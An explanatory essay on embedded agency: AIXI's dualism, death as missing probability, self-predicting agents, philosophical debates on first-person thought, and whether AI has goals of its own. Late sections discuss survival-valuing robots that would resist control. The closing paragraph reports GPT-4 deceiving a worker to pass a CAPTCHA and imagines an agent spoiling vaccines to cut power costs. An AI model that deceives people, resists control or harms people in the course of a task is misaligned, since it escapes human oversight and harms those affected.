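AIXI considers every computer program *q* that could be producing its experience. A universal computer *U* runs each program on the agent's actions, and a program is included only if its output matches the observations *o* and rewards *r*. Each included program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so a program three bits shorter gets eight times the weight. AIXI then works through every possible future up to the last step, *m*, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

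Suppose that only two programs fit AIXI's experience, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. If the shorter program is right, pressing a red button brings a reward of 1 and pressing a blue button brings nothing. If the longer one is right, red brings nothing and blue brings 3. The expected reward is 0.8 for red and 0.6 for blue, so AIXI presses red. No real computer could carry out the full calculation, which involves infinitely many programs.

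Demski and Garrabrant call AIXI "dualistic" because it stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs. They compare it to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He watches the screen and presses buttons, and never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Every physical AI system is in the position of Emmy, their embedded agent, who is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no clean boundary between herself and her surroundings, and she is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. Because she is made of the same stuff as everything else, she can reason about and alter herself, and other things can alter her too.

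An agent that reasoned like AIXI in Emmy's position would face the anvil problem, named after a thought experiment in which a robot drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen. In AIXI's formula, every program *q* receives the agent's actions as an input from outside, and every later step contains another "max", representing another choice by an undamaged AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI assumes no event in the environment can overwrite its policy. A robot running AIXI could learn by watching that anvils flatten other robots, and could even predict that its own camera image would go dark. But none of its hypotheses describes the anvil damaging the computer that makes its choices, or causing that computer to choose badly from then on.

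### Death as missing probability

AIXI can represent one kind of death, although it wasn't designed to. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output partway through, so the probabilities it assigns to its possible next percepts (each an observation together with a reward) can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where dying means receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. If AIXI gives one possible percept a probability of 0.7 and the only other one 0.2, its estimated chance of dying at this step is 0.1.

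They prove that an agent that maximizes reward treats death of this kind exactly like entering an absorbing state where the reward is 0 forever. Nobody chose this value, which arises because a future without percepts adds nothing to the sum of rewards, but it affects whether the agent prefers to live. Suppose an agent can live on with a reward of 0.4 per step or die at once. Death is worth 0, so it lives. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. Living on brings −0.6 per step and death is still worth 0, so the agent dies as soon as it can. If death were impossible, subtracting the same amount from every reward would leave the agent's preferences unchanged.

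Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows its environment and can take an action that leads to certain death. They point out that the agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it, and that the value it places on death appears nowhere in its workings. Crediting the first agent with a survival instinct would mean crediting the second with a death wish, even though the two differ only by a subtraction.

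AIXI does not know its environment in advance, and its own survival is misleading evidence about it. Suppose it starts out giving equal odds to two worlds that look identical, one safe and one with a 10% chance of killing it at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it considers the safe world about eight times as likely, even if it is in the dangerous one. Only its death would be evidence of danger, and it cannot learn from that. The longer it survives, the closer its estimate of the risk on the course it actually follows gets to zero, whatever the true risk. A robot that reasoned this way would become more confident of its safety after each narrow escape. It could keep believing that jumping off a cliff would kill it, but only if it stayed away from cliffs.

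The paper tentatively proposes using negative rewards as a safety measure, since an agent might then destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it became a threat to people. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent would bring its own dangers. Death is only one way to interpret the missing probability. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relates it to theories of imprecise probability, which deal with beliefs too vague for exact numbers.

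### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI cannot include itself among the possible worlds it considers, because a computer could at least approximate each of those worlds, and AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute removed this mismatch with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could make any fixed answer wrong by querying the oracle on whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then doing the opposite of what the answer suggests. The oracle answers at random in such cases, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong.

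An AIXI that uses this oracle can consider worlds containing agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach, partly because a computer with unlimited time could get ever closer to such an agent's behaviour. However, the approach still assumes unlimited computing power, so they find it unclear how the agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

Self-AIXI has a self-model for a more practical reason. With two actions and two percepts at each step, AIXI would have to consider about a trillion futures to look 20 steps ahead. In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that learns to predict its own actions from its record. It chooses its next action by the rule

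$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_t, a)$$

where *h* is its history, ξ is its mixture of hypotheses about the environment and ζ is a mixture of hypotheses about its own policy. *Q* is the reward that it expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. The long chain of maximizations in AIXI's formula has become a single one. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) puts it, the agent approximates AIXI's policy without exhaustive search.

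Suppose someone is deciding whether to pay $30 for a month at a gym, where each visit is worth $5 to them. A planner like AIXI assumes that it will choose well later, say by going 12 times, so it joins because the visits would be worth $60. A planner like Self-AIXI predicts from its past behavior that it will go only three times, which is worth $15, so it doesn't join. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people also plan like Self-AIXI, since we don't know which strategy we will end up following.

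Self-AIXI therefore has a self-model, but it uses the model only to forecast and gains no new final goal from it. The reward term in its formula does not imply self-interest, because the designers could replace it with the number of healthy trees in a forest and the agent would predict its own actions in the same way.

A self-model can also keep an agent from discovering that its predictions about itself are wrong. If it predicts that it would waste a gym membership, it never joins, and never finds out whether it would have gone. Catt and colleagues offered a proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but later work found gaps in it. The proof requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies Self-AIXI considers, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* had to use reflective oracles to construct a set of policies that meets this condition. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026)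 has the agent occasionally act at random, which forces it to test its expectations, and shows that this version comes close to optimal behaviour without the unjustified assumptions.

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way of putting AIXI into its own world. Their "joint AIXI" treats its actions and percepts as one sequence from a single source. Its actions become evidence about which world it is in, because each action favours the hypotheses that predicted it. They show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never properly learns an almost trivial environment that copies each action back, so that the agent sees 1 when it presses 1 and 0 when it presses 0. No computer program could generate those sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

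Joint AIXI does learn any deterministic environment of this general kind if its designers first rescale its probabilities so that they add up to 1 at each step. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open question. The rescaling has a drawback if Martin and colleagues are right about what the missing probability means, because it sets the agent's estimate of its chance of dying to zero.

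Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that agents should predict themselves because other agents will predict them. To forecast what a rival will do, an agent has to forecast what the rival expects of it, which depends on what the rival thinks the agent expects, and so on. Their agents hold beliefs about whole "universes" that each contain the agent and its surroundings. Their prediction method, the Reflective Universal Inductor, serves the function of a reflective oracle and keeps these mutual predictions consistent.

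Seeing itself as one of several copies can change how an agent behaves towards the others. Suppose that two copies of an AI system play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. An agent that treats the other copy's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other does. An agent that sees itself as one of two copies expects the other to make the same choice, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates. Decision theorists dispute whether this reasoning is sound, but both agents have the same aim, a high score of their own, and differ only in how they model their situation.

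Self-knowledge creates problems that a dualistic agent doesn't have. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. If it already knows that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, and the usual formula for what would happen if it took the $10 divides by zero. An agent that reasons by formal proof can have a worse problem. It can prove that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, because in logic anything follows from a false assumption. It then takes the $5, which makes the assumption that it takes the $10 false. Joint AIXI avoids the division by zero because it never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so some uncertainty about oneself may be useful.

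### When an embedded agent gains from modelling itself

A physical agent gains from a self-model when a fact about itself changes which action is best and neither its designers nor its past experience has already built the right response into its policy. The can-collecting robot's best choice depends on its battery, but it can learn how to respond by running flat, being rescued and adjusting a number in its table. It cannot learn this way from an accident that destroys it.

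A hypothetical warehouse robot can move ten boxes an hour over a wet ramp or eight an hour by a dry route. Each hour on the ramp ends with a 10% chance of a short circuit that disables the robot for the rest of the day. If its world model leaves out its own wiring, it takes the ramp and predicts that it will move 80 boxes in an eight-hour shift. On average it will move only 57, while it would move 64 by the dry route. In a shift of five hours or less, the ramp is better even with the short circuits, so including the wiring in its model would not change the robot's choice. It would not change the choice on a long shift either if a spare robot stood ready to take over, because the goal is to move boxes, regardless of which robot moves them.

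A fleet could arrive at the same behaviour without self-models. If a company lost some robots on the ramp and copied the policies of the rest, its robots would come to avoid the ramp through selection, as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. This method requires losing some robots and works only for dangers that recur. A single robot that must avoid a new danger the first time has to work out that water would reach its own circuits.

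Limited computing power gives an agent other reasons to model itself. A real system might do its task much better with more memory, which AIXI would have no use for. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a self-modelling agent can work out what extra resources are worth to it and keep competitors from predicting what it will do. A chess program with fixed time and hardware needs neither ability, because nothing in its task depends on what happens to the machine.

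In many of these cases, a third-person description gives the agent most of the information it needs. If the warehouse robot has read that robots of its model short-circuit on wet ramps, it only has to recognize that it is one of those robots, a step called self-location. Its designers could make that step unnecessary by building the risk into its route planner. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that has to take the step unaided needs a first-person thought to do it.

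## Whether acting requires a first-person thought

A robot that has read about the dangers facing its model, but hasn't recognized that it is one of those robots, is like Perry in the supermarket example from *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979). Perry followed a trail of sugar around the store, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Finally Perry realized that he was the shopper, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his cart.

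Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He changed his behaviour because he formed a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess". No other way of referring to him explains the change as well. "John Perry is making a mess" would make him look in his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". Words like "I", "here" and "now" are called indexicals because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry called the "I" in his belief essential because replacing it destroys the explanation.

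Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, took the idea to its limit with two gods who know every fact about their world that can be stated without indexicals. Neither knows which of the two gods he is. Each might know that the god in the east can reach a certain rock, for example, without knowing whether to reach for it himself. A complete world model can therefore lack self-location. (AIXI never faces this problem, because it has no place in its world to find.)

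These cases show that a first-person thought sometimes determines whether someone acts. Many philosophers have drawn the much stronger conclusion that every action needs one.

### Acting without "I"

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, reject the stronger claim. In their main example, someone is about to shoot François, who ducks under a table. The usual explanation includes his beliefs that he is François and that he himself is in danger. Cappelen and Dever explain the action using only his belief that François is about to be shot, his desire that François not be shot, and his belief that François won't be shot if François ducks. They consider this explanation complete. Their opponents hold that an explanation without "I" is *necessarily* incomplete, so a single complete one would refute this view, even if people never act this way.

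The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that someone could have all three attitudes and still not duck, because he believes he is somebody else. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* is that paralysis or weakness of will could also stop François from ducking, yet nobody concludes that a full explanation of why he ducks must mention their absence. A mistaken belief about who he is may be another such obstacle, in which case François would need to be free of that mistake but wouldn't need the belief "I am François".

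Cappelen and Dever still have to explain how a thought about François moves François's body and nobody else's. One possible explanation is their "Action Inventory Model", in which each agent has many third-person intentions and a limited stock of actions it can perform. An agent acts when one of its intentions matches an action in its stock. Otherwise, the intention has no effect. If François and a bystander both intend that François duck, only François ducks, because only he has that action in his stock. Cappelen and Dever offer the model as one way action could work and don't claim that human action works this way.

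They also imagine an absent-minded boss who says "Beer!" and gets one because his assistants keep track of where he and the beer are. The assistants may need first-person beliefs, they say, but the boss doesn't, and he still acts. This is a fair answer to a claim about the boss. But if the question is what a machine must contain, the assistants count as parts of the machine, and that information has only moved from one part to another.

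Companies are a more realistic example. Cappelen and Dever, in *Acting Without Me* (2020), argue that Apple acts intentionally when it announces a phone to win customers, although it has no first-person states. Some philosophers think such states locate objects relative to oneself or guide one's own body, but Apple has no clear location and no ordinary body. Others think they come from a special inner source of knowledge, like the sense of where one's limbs are, but Apple could learn its profits from a newspaper and still act on that information.

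Cappelen and Dever use a thought experiment to answer the objection that Apple's actions depend on its employees' first-person thoughts. A sealed machine flips a coin each morning to settle which of two spokespeople speaks for Apple. One announces a price rise and the other a price cut. Apple has then done one of the two, but nobody knows which, so no one's belief about being the real spokesperson determined which action Apple took. Readers who doubt that companies literally have beliefs won't accept this as a counterexample, but it still shows that an organization can behave in a goal-directed way without any central representation of itself.

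### Prosser's regress

Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, replies with an argument about what an agent needs to know to act on an object. To pick up a cup, Sam needs to know where it is in relation to him. Suppose he has this information only in the form "the cup is to Sam's left". Anyone else in the room could have the same information, and would have to act on Sam to make him pick up the cup. If Sam has only this information, he too would have to act on Sam, which requires information about his own relation to Sam. If that information also has the form "Sam is related to Sam in such a way", he needs a further piece, and so on without end. The regress stops only when he has information of the form "the cup is to the left", which he can use without identifying anyone.

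Prosser calls information like this "first-person redundant". He illustrates it with a creature that lives on a line and shoots out its tongue when food is exactly one metre away. An observer would need two numbers to predict this, such as 3 metres for the creature's position and 4 metres for the food's. The creature needs only one, the time an echo takes to come back from the food. Having a representation of itself as well would make no difference to its hunting.

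The regress is convincing for agents that have to aim their movements at things. Prosser allows that a god might act just by specifying a result, and he limits his conclusion to the kinds of action that people commonly perform. But the regress stops at a state that doesn't have to represent the agent at all. Prosser says that such states aren't indexical in any important way, and that his argument would still work if they operated below conscious thought. A heat-seeking missile that registers its target as five degrees to the left has information of the right form. So the argument shows that an agent needs information organized around its own position, but not that it needs a self-model.

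### Gjelsvik on intentional action

Gjelsvik, in *Indexicals*, starts from the view that doing something intentionally means making a proposition true while knowing, without having to observe oneself, that one is doing so. His evidence is a kind of error he calls an executive mistake. A person in a lift may know which button to press and still press the wrong one. None of their beliefs was false, so the mistake was entirely in the action.

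Only the person who acts can make a mistake of this kind, and Gjelsvik thinks this determines what an intention must contain. Agents perform only their own actions, so when they act intentionally, they commit to doing the thing *themselves*. The proposition they make true must therefore present them in a way that leaves them no room for doubt about who is meant. "I am turning left" meets this requirement, but "Rolf is turning left" does not, because a driver named Rolf might not know that he is Rolf.

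The weak step in the argument is the inference from whose action it is to the content of the intention. If agents can perform only their own actions, their intentions may not need to specify the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the content of François's intention might simply be "to duck". In that case, he also can't misidentify the agent, because his intention doesn't specify one.

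Gjelsvik's standard for intentional action is also demanding. It may fit a person who can say what they are doing and why, but a system can steer outcomes without meeting it. If a robot riding a lift presses the wrong button because its finger slips, it too has made an error of execution. Engineers can explain the error by comparing the movement its controller commanded with the one its motor produced.

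### Ninan's bear

Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, sets aside whether every action needs a first-person attitude, because he thinks the answer would reveal little about the nature of belief. He asks instead how first-person beliefs differ from others in their effects. Al and Betty are hiking when a bear starts to chase Al. Both know this and want the bear to leave. Al believes "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", so he rolls up. Betty believes "If Al rolls up in a ball, the bear will leave". Her belief is true in exactly the same circumstances as his, but it gives her no reason to roll up.

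Beliefs that aren't first-person work differently. If Carl and Diane both believe that Mark Twain's grave is in Elmira, and both want to visit it, both have a reason to go to Elmira. Diane's belief can match Carl's both in how it represents the world and in what it moves her to do, whereas Betty's can match Al's in either respect but not both. Ninan suggests that a great many first-person beliefs can't be matched in both respects, but that all other beliefs can.

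Al and Betty are a better case than the messy shopper because neither is confused about who anyone is. Cappelen and Dever point out that someone looking for Clark Kent might also keep walking past Superman until he learns that they are the same man. They conclude that the shopper's story shows only what happens when people fail to connect two ways of thinking about one thing.

Cappelen and Dever can still say that "Al rolls up" is an action available to Al and not to Betty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections to this sort of answer:

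- **Shared actions.** Ninan argued in 2016 that we also need to describe actions in a way that applies to everyone. Rolling up in a ball is something both hikers can do, so its availability doesn't explain why only Al does it.
- **Unknown powers.** Stephan Torre imagines a bystander, Anais, who has the magical power to make François duck but doesn't know it. She presumably wouldn't use it, so having an action available is not enough to explain performing it.

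Ninan's objection matters if we want general laws of behaviour that cover every agent. It doesn't show that the process inside Al must include an "I", since a fixed connection from "Al rolls up" to Al's muscles would produce the same movement. Torre's objection works against agents that choose from a list of things they know they can do. If Anais's power worked like a reflex, François would duck as soon as she intended it, and both would be surprised.

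### "Now" but not "I"

Agents may need to think "now" even if they can act without thinking "I". Morgan (2023) defends this view in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*. In one example, Ofra intends that the charity Oxfam receive a donation, and she reaches into her pocket for a banknote. Her intention is about Oxfam, not herself. Processes below the level of thought select the pocket and the banknote, just as they select which shoulder muscles to use.

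Morgan says that any explanation of an action must show both why this agent acted and why the agent acted at that time. Ofra's intention explains why she is the one who acted simply because it is hers, since one person's intentions cannot become another person's actions. Morgan tests this with a case where someone takes remote control of an unconscious person's body and uses it to shoot the president. The controller has committed the murder, and the unconscious person has done nothing.

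Time works differently because intentions last. Suppose Daniel does a physiotherapy exercise at 12:03. He may have had the intention since breakfast, so having it at 12:03 doesn't explain why he acts then. An intention to exercise at some time doesn't explain it either. An intention to exercise at 12:03 does, but only if he realizes that it is 12:03 *now*. Morgan's point is that an agent exists at many times but is only one agent, so Daniel has to select when to act but not who to be.

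One objection is that people do select agents when they delegate. Ofra, for example, could have asked her friend Herman to make the donation. Morgan answers that asking Herman would still have been Ofra's action. Using her own hand and asking Herman are two means of donating, and the way she is built could determine which she uses without a first-person thought.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan suggested that each person has an inner name for herself, connected directly to the control of her body, and that the word "I" expresses this name. The name is not an indexical, because it refers to her as any name refers to its bearer. Morgan argues in an earlier paper, *Temporal indexicals are essential*, that nothing similar could work for "now". An inner word that refers to three o'clock at three and to eight o'clock at eight is an indexical by definition. If each moment had its own name instead,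 an agent could use each name only once, so it could never develop a stable habit of acting on that name.

Morgan's contrast is persuasive for intentions to act later, but less so for systems that store no plans. A thermostat sends a signal when the temperature falls below 19 degrees, and the heater turns on when the signal arrives. Morgan doubts that lower-level processes could move a body without an instruction that involves "now", but an instruction that runs as soon as it arrives doesn't have to contain a time. He could reply that a thermostat does not act intentionally. A computer that must start a backup at 12:03 is closer to Daniel, because it has to compare the stored time with a clock, and the clock reading serves as "now". Any agent that makes plans for later needs something like this.

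### A wire to a body, and a representation of being that body

A mechanism that connects a decision to a particular body can determine which body moves, and so can a representation of *being* that body. Every system that acts has the mechanism, but it may lack the representation. People who argue that action needs a first-person element often show that the agent has the mechanism and then conclude that it has the representation.

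In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry says that many readers misunderstood him, and that he never claimed people need an inner "I" or "now" to act. When he sees a full mug of beer in front of him, he learns something about himself, namely that he has a beer within reach. If he then drinks it, he does something to himself. Neither step requires an inner word for himself, because his eyes give him information about his own surroundings and his arm brings the mug to his own mouth. He adds that this design is efficient because it can work in millions of creatures in different places.

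Robots can use the same design. A factory might have 50 identical arms, each with its own controller and a camera mounted on its gripper. All the controllers run the same program, which moves the gripper towards the nearest part until the gap closes. If a camera shows a part 12 centimetres to the left, the controller sends a command to move 12 centimetres left. The program doesn't name any arm, and the controller's output wire determines which one moves. If a technician connects controller 3 to arm 4 by mistake, controller 3 will move the wrong arm, but not because of a false belief, since it has no beliefs about which arm is its own.

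Now suppose the factory replaces the 50 cameras with one on the ceiling. Every controller receives the same picture of 50 arms, and its program needs to know which arm it controls. An engineer could enter the arm's number in advance. Otherwise, the program could command a small twitch and see which arm moves. It would then have located its own arm in a third-person picture, which the version with its own camera never had to do.

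The problem is sharper for a program that has to find itself among copies. Say four identical processes are running on one computer, numbered 4101 to 4104. All four receive a message that process 4103 has faulty data and must stop, while the others should continue. Each has a command that stops whichever process issues it. Like Lewis's gods, they all have the same information and don't know which one they are. If they follow the same fixed rule, either all of them stop or none does. If they can't communicate, the best they can do is for each to stop with a probability of one in four. The chance that 4103 stops and the other three continue is then

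$$\frac{1}{4} \times \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^3 \approx 10.5\%$$

They can do much better if each process requests its own number from the operating system. The same request returns 4101 to one process and 4103 to another, just as "I" refers to a different person depending on who says it. Each process then compares its number with the one in the message and stops if they match. This is self-location, and it takes only one stored number and a comparison. By Prosser's relaxed standard, a system has a belief whenever attributing one to it helps explain what it does, so process 4103 believes that it is 4103. By Gjelsvik's standard, it probably has no first-person thought.

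Whether a process in this example needs to locate itself depends on which commands are available. If the operating system also accepts the command "stop process 4103", any of the four can issue it without knowing its own number, because the operating system matches the number to the right process. A system has to locate itself when its information identifies a target by name or description but its actions affect only itself. Knowing its own number doesn't give a process a reason to keep running, and process 4103 uses that knowledge to shut itself down.

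## The view that real goals require a self with something to lose

Some philosophers and biologists argue that a goal requires someone for whom success is better than failure, and that only a system that has to work to stay in existence qualifies. A program that can be restarted from a saved file loses nothing by shutting down, because an operator could start it again a year later and it would run exactly as before. They think this is why such a program has no goals in the full sense of the word.

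The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the idea its best-known form in the 1960s. A stone lasts without doing anything, but an organism falls apart unless it takes in food, replaces its parts and expels waste. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes Jonas on metabolism: "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the organization that makes this possible and named it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". As the neuroscientist Anil Seth explains in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), an autopoietic system continually regenerates its own parts, and the processes that do this also maintain a boundary around it. A cell's metabolism, for example, makes the proteins and fats that form its membrane and the pumps in it. The membrane and pumps then maintain the chemical conditions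 that metabolism needs. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

Di Paolo thinks this organization is also why things can be good or bad for a cell. Sugar keeps a bacterium's network of processes running, and a poison breaks it down. Petrol is good for a car only because somebody wants to drive it.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from what existing definitions of an agent have in common, which is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They turn this into three conditions that are each necessary and jointly sufficient:

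- **Individuality.** The system must mark itself off from its surroundings. It does so by being a network of processes in which each process depends on another, supports another and would run down if isolated.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system itself, rather than its environment, must adjust how the two interact.
- **Normativity.** The system must make these adjustments according to norms that come from its own need to keep going.

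A gas in a container fails the first condition, because only the container holds it together. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but it fails the second condition because the mother is the one acting. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease fail the third, because they originate in the person's own body but don't follow any of the person's norms. A bacterium that swims towards sugar to feed its metabolism meets all three conditions.

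The second condition is hard to make precise. It can't just mean that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Barandiaran and colleagues propose three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

The agent's state *S* and the environment's state *E* each affect how the other changes. *Q* stands for the conditions under which they interact, and *p* for those the agent can alter during a period *T*. A diver and a person who has slipped off a cliff fall in much the same way, so the equations for *S* and *E* hardly distinguish them. But the diver changed *p* by using their own muscles to move from solid ground into free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or an ordinary variable, so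 the test is not fully objective.

An agent of this kind has to *be* a self, meaning something that keeps itself in existence, but it doesn't need a self-model. A swimming bacterium, for example, detects only the rise and fall of a chemical signal and has no access to its own movement through space. Barandiaran and colleagues add that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since other things, such as a set of habits, might sustain themselves in a similar way.

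Defenders of the view need this broader idea of a self to make sense of some human goals. A hunger striker acts against the needs of her metabolism, but it would be odd to deny that her goal is real. They could answer that her habits and commitments form an identity, which she maintains while harming her body. That answer is coherent, but it stretches the meaning of self-preservation a long way. A chatbot that keeps up a consistent character by rereading what it has already written might then be a borderline case.

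### Applying the view to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues that AI systems are tools and will remain so. He argues that an algorithm's goals always come from the people who supply its instructions, objective and data. Anyone can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance, and it does no work to stay in existence. Jaeger holds that a bacterium's agency requires neither cognition nor intention, so his objection doesn't depend on whether algorithms think. He accepts that software could imitate self-production, but points out that a program doesn't build the chip it runs on, whereas a cell's genes help produce the enzymes that read them.

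Jaeger concludes that current methods are extremely unlikely to produce general intelligence, which he thinks requires the ability to set one's own goals and deal with ill-defined problems. Later results count against this forecast. Jaeger listed common sense among the abilities that algorithms lack, but *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reports that language models have passed common-sense tests designed to be especially hard for them. Rapid progress has also forced the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark for general intelligence, to release harder versions. Jaeger could reply that passing other people's tests is different from setting one's own goals, but that would mean a system can be very capable without setting its own goals.

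Barandiaran and Almendros go through the three conditions for language models:

- **Individuality.** It is hard even to say what the system is. The candidates include the text being processed, the network that transforms it and the hardware underneath, and none of them produces or maintains itself.
- **Normativity.** The model's standards come from a training objective that other people chose, and failing to meet them puts the model in no danger. Barandiaran and Almendros also observe that a model can often identify its mistake when someone asks, but doesn't notice it otherwise. This is weaker evidence than it was, because, as they acknowledge, developers now train models to check their own work.
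- **Interactional asymmetry.** Language models partly meet this condition. A prompt sets a model going like a ball rolling downhill, but a model that writes plans and notes for itself can reshape the hill as it rolls. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and directs himself with written notes.

They conclude that language models carry out operations, which people define for them, rather than actions, which an agent defines for itself. The operations still have the structure of purposeful behaviour, because the models learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes.

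### Machines built to look after themselves

Some researchers agree that goals need an owner and want to build one. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), complain that engineers equate intelligence with achieving goals and never ask "whose goals?" They argue that in an unpredictable world, an intelligent agent should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation. They base this on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its temperature and other conditions within survivable limits. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, in Science News, describes the proposal to build robots that sense threats to their own existence. These robots would be expected to develop something like feelings to guide their responses.

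Whether such a robot would have goals of its own depends on how its builders make it. Suppose they give it a soft skin and a program that deducts points whenever the skin tears. Barandiaran and colleagues would not count this as agency, because they exclude systems that merely optimize a function someone else has fixed. They require an agent's actions to affect its ability to continue existing. If a tear let in water that gradually destroyed the controller, the robot would come closer to agency, although its builders would still have designed it that way. It is unclear how much of its own upkeep a machine would have to do before its norms counted as its own.

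A robot like this would also be harder to control. If it valued its own survival as an end, it would have a reason to resist anyone who threatened it, whatever its task. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of full agency in language models may be a deliberate safety feature. They argue that a system that makes its own norms can adopt other people's, but is also "open to revolt".

### Acting as if gathering evidence for one's own existence

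Active inference, a theory of perception and action based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, gives a more mathematical account of self-maintenance. An animal can survive in only a small share of the conditions it might meet, so it has to keep its sensory readings within a typical range. Suppose a lizard's model of the world assigns 95% probability to "warm" readings and 5% to "cold" ones. The surprisal of a reading *o* is −ln *p*(*o*), which is 0.05 for warm and 3.0 for cold. A lizard that stays alive keeps its average surprisal low.

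Surprisal is usually too hard to calculate, because it depends on every possible cause of a reading. The lizard can instead reduce its free energy, which is never smaller than the surprisal:

$$F = -\ln p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s|o)\big]$$

Here *q*(*s*) is the lizard's estimate of what is causing its readings, and the second term measures how far that estimate is from the best possible one. The lizard can shrink the second term by improving its estimate, for example by registering that a cloud has covered the sun. It can shrink the first term only by changing its readings, perhaps by crawling onto a warm rock.

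The probability that a model gives to data is also the standard measure of how strongly the data support the model. Each warm reading is therefore evidence for a model in which the lizard is warm, and the lizard produces more of this evidence by crawling onto the rock. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls this "self-evidencing".

None of this requires a self-model. Seth points out that a "belief" in this theory is a probability distribution, not necessarily a psychological belief. As in Virgo and colleagues' theorem, it may be only an observer's interpretation of a physical state, such as a chemical concentration in a cell. The cell gathers evidence for its own existence only in the sense that the readings it "expects" are also the ones it needs to survive. This is a fact about its chemistry that the cell doesn't have to represent. A thermostat that "expects" 20 degrees fits the same formula,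 but its survival doesn't depend on keeping the room at that temperature.

Animals with brains can do better by modelling their own bodies. When a person stands up, their blood pressure briefly rises, which keeps them from fainting. Seth argues that brains predict signals from inside the body mainly to control its condition, and that emotions arise from these predictions.

Seth also uses the free energy principle to argue that consciousness probably depends on life. *Steam-engine naturalism* rejects his case against artificial consciousness. A comment in *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who accepts the principle should think conscious language models *more* likely. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, a machine might have something to lose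 without being alive, as Barandiaran and colleagues already allow.

### Which conclusions need goals in the full sense

Jonas and his successors give good reasons to doubt that today's language models have goals in the full sense. But an optimizer only needs to be able to reliably steer the world towards particular outcomes, and they give no reason to think a language model can't do that.

Most conclusions about risk depend only on whether a system steers toward an outcome. Suppose a software agent assigned to cut a hospital's electricity bill switches off a freezer full of vaccines. The vaccines spoil whether or not the agent had anything at stake. Harari, the historian who warned that AI can acquire a will to survive, often describes a test in which GPT-4 asked a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep robots off a website, and claimed to have a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine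 calls his account "wildly misleading" and argues that such stories reveal more about people than about language models. But even in Harari's account, researchers gave GPT-4 its goal, and that goal was enough to produce the lie.

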